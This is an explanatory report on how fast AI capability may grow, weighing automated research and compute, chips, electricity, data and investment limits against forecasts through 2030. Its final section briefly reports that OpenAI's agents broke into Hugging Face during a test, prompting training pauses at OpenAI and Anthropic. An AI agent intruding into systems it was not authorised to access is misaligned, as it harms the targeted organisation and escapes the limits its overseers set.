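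Agents are also better at some kinds of work than others. In the laboratories' own tests, they generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but solved few complicated debugging problems. In early 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra let AI attempt four research projects by itself and found weaknesses in how it chose ideas and carried them out.

An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that AI can complete the whole research process, but workshops accept more tentative work than the main conferences, so it doesn't show that AI can match the researchers it would have to replace.

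### Acceleration in checkable tasks, and spurts that end

If AI agents do best on tasks where a computer can verify the answer, progress may speed up only on those tasks. A program can check whether new code runs faster or a proof is valid, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the successful ones. Chan and colleagues expect this approach to work well for AI research, but less well in fields such as biology, where real-world feedback is slow and expensive.

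Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that people pay for. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research for algorithmic progress to accelerate. AI could become superhuman at optimising code and proving theorems while its ability to run a business or plan a patient's care improved at the old pace. Faster progress could still spread to the broad abilities, for instance if an AI system that only optimises algorithms discovered one that learns from as few examples as people do.

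An acceleration in AI research can also end. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, each improvement noticeably reduces the computation needed for training and helps to produce better AI. But once that process takes almost no computation, training is only twice as efficient as at the start, and further improvements to the process hardly matter. Some algorithms can also be improved only so far. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

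The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can therefore hold for a while and then fail, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". During the spurt, measurements would match those at the start of an explosion, just as the two logistic curves with different ceilings were indistinguishable at first. A laboratory could tell the difference only by examining which parts of its work AI was improving and how much more each part could improve.

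### How long each round takes

Even if the feedback loop stays strong, the time needed to train each new model limits its speed. Chan and colleagues note that the training run alone can take three months or more. If a new generation takes nine months of research and three of training, instantaneous research would cut the total from twelve months to three. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient algorithms also shorten training.

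Real AI systems improve in steps. Ord shows that if every step takes at least some fixed time, ability stays finite over any finite period, however large the steps become, because only finitely many steps fit into that period. Most models of AI speeding up AI research instead treat improvement as continuous, and in those models, growth that keeps accelerating usually becomes infinite in a finite time.

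Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first four rounds multiply AI's capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. After a year, AI would be 32,768 times as capable. A minimum time per round therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but it doesn't rule out a singularity in Kurzweil's sense. Ord found that Kurzweil had argued in 2003 for an equation that avoids this infinity, dA/dt = kA log A, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That equation gives the double exponential growth described in his 2001 essay.

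## Chips, electricity and money for AI data centres

As far as Cunningham and colleagues can tell, AI does not yet speed up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Companies therefore still have to add computers every year to keep up the pace, and so far they have added them very fast. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Kurzweil's model assumes that spending on computation rises exponentially, but in practice chip makers, power companies and investors have to supply the chips, electricity and money.

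### Training runs grow faster than the supply of chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant, and the figures didn't yet include sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if engineers train each model for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale, to longer training runs. Without them, fivefold growth would have been about 2.9-fold. But a model that trained for more than a year would finish with outdated methods, so this source of growth may run out after 2027.

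The leading laboratories can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at that time at 12 to 16 million, so the five laboratories used 38 to 51 per cent of it. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If all five laboratories quadrupled their computing power every year and the world's stock kept tripling, they would need every AI chip on Earth at some point between spring 2028 and spring 2029. They would have to slow down earlier, because other companies need chips too.

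Chips were already scarce in 2026. The hourly rental price of a graphics chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, although the two companies compete.

### Checking a forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as many operations as were used to train GPT-4. The table shows the largest run that each constraint would allow.

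| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity at several connected sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing results between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Growth has roughly kept to this schedule. The largest training runs in mid-2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the study assumed a fourfold increase every year, which gives 2 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶. It was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, when the study's trend would have reached 8 × 10²⁶. But laboratories now publish little about their training, so a larger run may well have gone unnoticed. If Grok 4 still holds the record, the largest runs will have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach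 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

The study's forecast for chips also looks accurate. The forecast was for production to rise by 30 to 100 per cent a year and for new chips to get 44 per cent faster each year. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of new chips grows 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and the actual figure is 2.5-fold.

The study's electricity forecast was probably too low. It projected that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, compared with 3 gigawatts across North America at the end of 2023. By January 2026 the world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July they were using tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

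### Chips and memory

The main obstacles to producing AI chips in 2024 were shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and of advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Capacity to make the processors themselves was less of a constraint. The two million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to sell that year would have used only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation.

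Packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, but TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024 and then increase it by 60 per cent a year through 2026. Memory production is harder to expand. Manufacturers first converted production lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, but once they run out of lines to convert, they need new factories. The American company Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and, at the end of 2025, expected its first output in 2027.

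Customers have also found alternatives to Nvidia. Google designs its Tensor Processing Units with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. But these chips use the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's, so they reduce dependence on Nvidia more than on its suppliers.

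### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study expected electricity to be the first constraint to bind. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large, but the study expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take

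27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts,

or nearly 6 gigawatts. That is more than most large power stations produce.

Building the power supply costs little compared with the chips. An H100 costs around 30,000 dollars and needs 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, or about 17,600 dollars per kilowatt. A gas power station costs about 900 dollars per kilowatt, 5 per cent of that. This percentage will rise, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient, but AI companies could still afford the power supply.

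Time is the bigger problem. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years, and a large transformer takes up to two years to arrive. But connecting a new plant to the American grid has recently taken about five years, and a new transmission line takes about ten. A data centre's owner can therefore have the building and the chips ready long before the grid can supply them with electricity.

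Owners have partly got around this by generating power on site. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. It did this partly by placing gas turbines beside the building, and local groups accused it of running them without the necessary air permits. But turbine makers have long waiting lists for their larger models.

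Another way is to let the grid reduce a data centre's supply when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing American power systems could serve about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their maximum yearly consumption. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks in local transmission lines. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency.

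Companies can also spread one training run over several sites. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites then exchange their changes to the model's weights. Around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, distance would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange. A 300-day run could include 240 million exchanges, more than enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. The companies would need much more capacity on the cables between sites, but the extra capacity is cheap compared with the chips.

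*Compute scaling will slow down* argues that projects take longer as they get bigger. But the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months, which would be the slowdown the paper predicts.

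### Training data

The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion. The amount of computation this can support follows from two rules of thumb. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and computation goes furthest with about 20 tokens per weight. With 500 trillion tokens, the ideal model has 25 trillion weights, and training it takes

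6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

That is less than half of the 2 × 10²⁹ forecast for 2030. The study projected that the web's text would grow by only about 50 per cent by then, because demand from AI companies doesn't make people write more. Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, enough to raise the limit to about 2.4 × 10²⁹. But nobody knows how much a model learns about, say, law or chemistry from videos.

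AI can also produce its own training data, which works best where a computer can check the answers. The study estimated that this could double the computation needed for a training run, an increase that companies could probably manage.

Something like this has since happened. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which it had trained on many attempts at problems with checkable answers. Since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. So a shortage of text has not slowed overall progress so far, although it may still hold AI back in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

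### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). By late October they planned to invest between 720 and 740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of this money goes into AI data centres, though some pays for warehouses and ordinary computing.

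The output of the United States is about 30 trillion dollars a year. Spending that starts at 725 billion and grows by 77 per cent a year reaches that level after

ln(30,000 / 725) / ln 1.77 ≈ 6.5 years.

If American output grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, the date is only about seven months later. The four companies would run short of resources to invest long before then, because their spending would exceed all current investment in the American economy in 3.7 years. Jones and Tonetti put that investment at 20 per cent of output, or about 6 trillion dollars. The companies can also build and borrow abroad, but the rest of the world's output would add only a few years.

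Faster growth in computing power would use up the money sooner. Since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more computing power each year. The table assumes that this continues and that all spending buys chips at the same rate.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in new computing power | Years until spending equals US output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5-fold | never |
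| 20% | 1.8-fold | 20 |
| 77% | 2.6-fold | 6.5 |
| 168% | 4-fold | 3.8 |
| 236% | 5-fold | 3.1 |

The computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, close to what a 77 per cent annual rise in spending should buy. Once laboratories stop lengthening their training runs and taking a larger share of the available computing power, spending would have to more than triple each year to keep training compute growing fivefold, which could last only about three years. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold each year would still grow, but more slowly, doubling every 1.7 years.

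### Borrowing to build

The companies can no longer pay for all of this investment with cash from their operations, although most of them still hold large reserves. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that investment by the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, and cash from their operations by 23 per cent. On those trends, investment would overtake cash in about the third quarter, and it did. The five invested 230.4 billion dollars in their latest quarter, 31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its investment with cash from its operations.

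If both trends continue for another year, the gap will be nearly 150 billion dollars a quarter. To cover it, the five companies would have to raise about twice as much from bonds as now, or sell more shares. They issued bonds worth 218 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, or about 73 billion a quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already raised 85 billion dollars by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

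Investors are getting nervous. Alphabet lost almost 13 per cent of its market value, about 500 billion dollars, in one day after reporting its third-quarter results (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), although slower growth in its search business contributed to the fall. In a November Bank of America survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in investment within six months.

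Most forecasts still have spending rising in 2027, but by a smaller percentage than in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars, a rise of about 37 per cent. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate of up to 1.16 trillion, which would be a rise of about 60 per cent if it covers the same companies. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by 5 billion dollars because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, so late deliveries were limiting its investment more than money was.

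### Can AI revenue pay for more computers?

The main argument against a spending limit is that AI will generate the money needed. If better AI raises output, part of the extra output can be spent on more chips, which produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis. It resembles the older loop in which more food supported more people, who then had more ideas.

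AI companies' revenue is growing even faster than investment. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put it above 65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was near 70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about 135 billion dollars.

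That is less than a fifth of what the four large companies plan to invest in 2026, but chips and buildings last for several years. Google says that about 65 per cent of its technical investment goes into servers and network equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last between seven and forty. If the other companies divide their spending in the same way and the buildings last twenty years on average, the 725 billion dollars for 2026 comes to about 91 billion a year. If investment then grows by 77 per cent a year, the purchases of 2026, 2027 and 2028 together would cost about 540 billion a year. AI would have to bring in more than that to cover electricity and staff as well.

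Revenue would have to quadruple in about two years to reach that level. This is clearly possible for companies growing as fast as Anthropic, and sales to other cloud customers help too. But the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years. Across the American economy that is worth about 420 billion dollars a year, which is less than the computers would cost, and AI's customers would want to keep some of the gain. If productivity rises only that fast, AI revenue could not pay for investment that grows by 77 per cent a year.

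The reply is much stronger if AI can take over whole jobs. Epoch AI's 2024 study puts the world's total pay at around 60 trillion dollars a year, so even a small part of it would justify investing trillions. But at its 2025 growth rate of tenfold a year, Anthropic's revenue would reach 6.5 trillion dollars by July 2028, more than a fifth of American output, so by then either AI will be doing a large share of the world's work or Anthropic's revenue will be growing much more slowly.

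### How slower growth in compute would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(AC).

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so progress depends on experimental compute E:

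dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) E^λ.

This is the usual research equation, with φ written as 1 − β. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate g, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing at the rate (λ/β)g. Suppose training compute also grows at the rate g, and each 1 per cent rise in AC lengthens the time horizon by γ per cent. Then

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g.

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too. The effect is this large because slower compute growth delays the discovery of better algorithms as well as making training runs smaller.

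As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A straight line on a logarithmic graph fitted the time horizons well, although they levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The result is consistent with the model being tested, but two families are not much evidence.

They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, rather than in 2029 under the old trend. It would reach 80 per cent seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, going from one-hour to one-month tasks requires about 7.4 doublings of task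 length, which would take 4.3 years at seven months each and 8.6 years at fourteen months each.

Recent history suggests that these delays may be too long. In the data behind the model, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon had grown at almost the same rate. OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025, so the time horizon should have done the same. METR instead found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. Something other than compute must have contributed, perhaps the new training of reasoning models. The model also assumes that only experimental compute limits research on algorithms. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of it, the forecast no longer holds.

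### Local opposition and voluntary pauses

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the growth of AI computing to continue until 2030, but lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons it might not. Regulation is already a constraint in some places. By March 2025, local opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of American data-centre projects and delayed $46 billion worth, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition.

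Developers move or change many of these projects instead of cancelling them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, partly because of the water it would use. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and pursued the project outside the city's control. Opposition has so far had no obvious effect on the industry's growth, since the computing power of new chips still rises 2.5-fold a year. It could matter more if states or countries began to refuse permission, because they are harder to avoid than one city.

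AI companies have also paused some of their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused most training of its most capable models, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

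A two-week pause is too short to show up in measurements of AI progress. At 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about half a point in two weeks, less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Researchers can also keep working on ideas while training is on hold, which reduces the loss. If every leading laboratory stopped training for six months, the index would fall about seven points behind its trend, which is easy to measure. Once they resumed, progress would continue at the old pace, six months late. A pause could cap progress only if it became permanent and covered every company able to train leading models.
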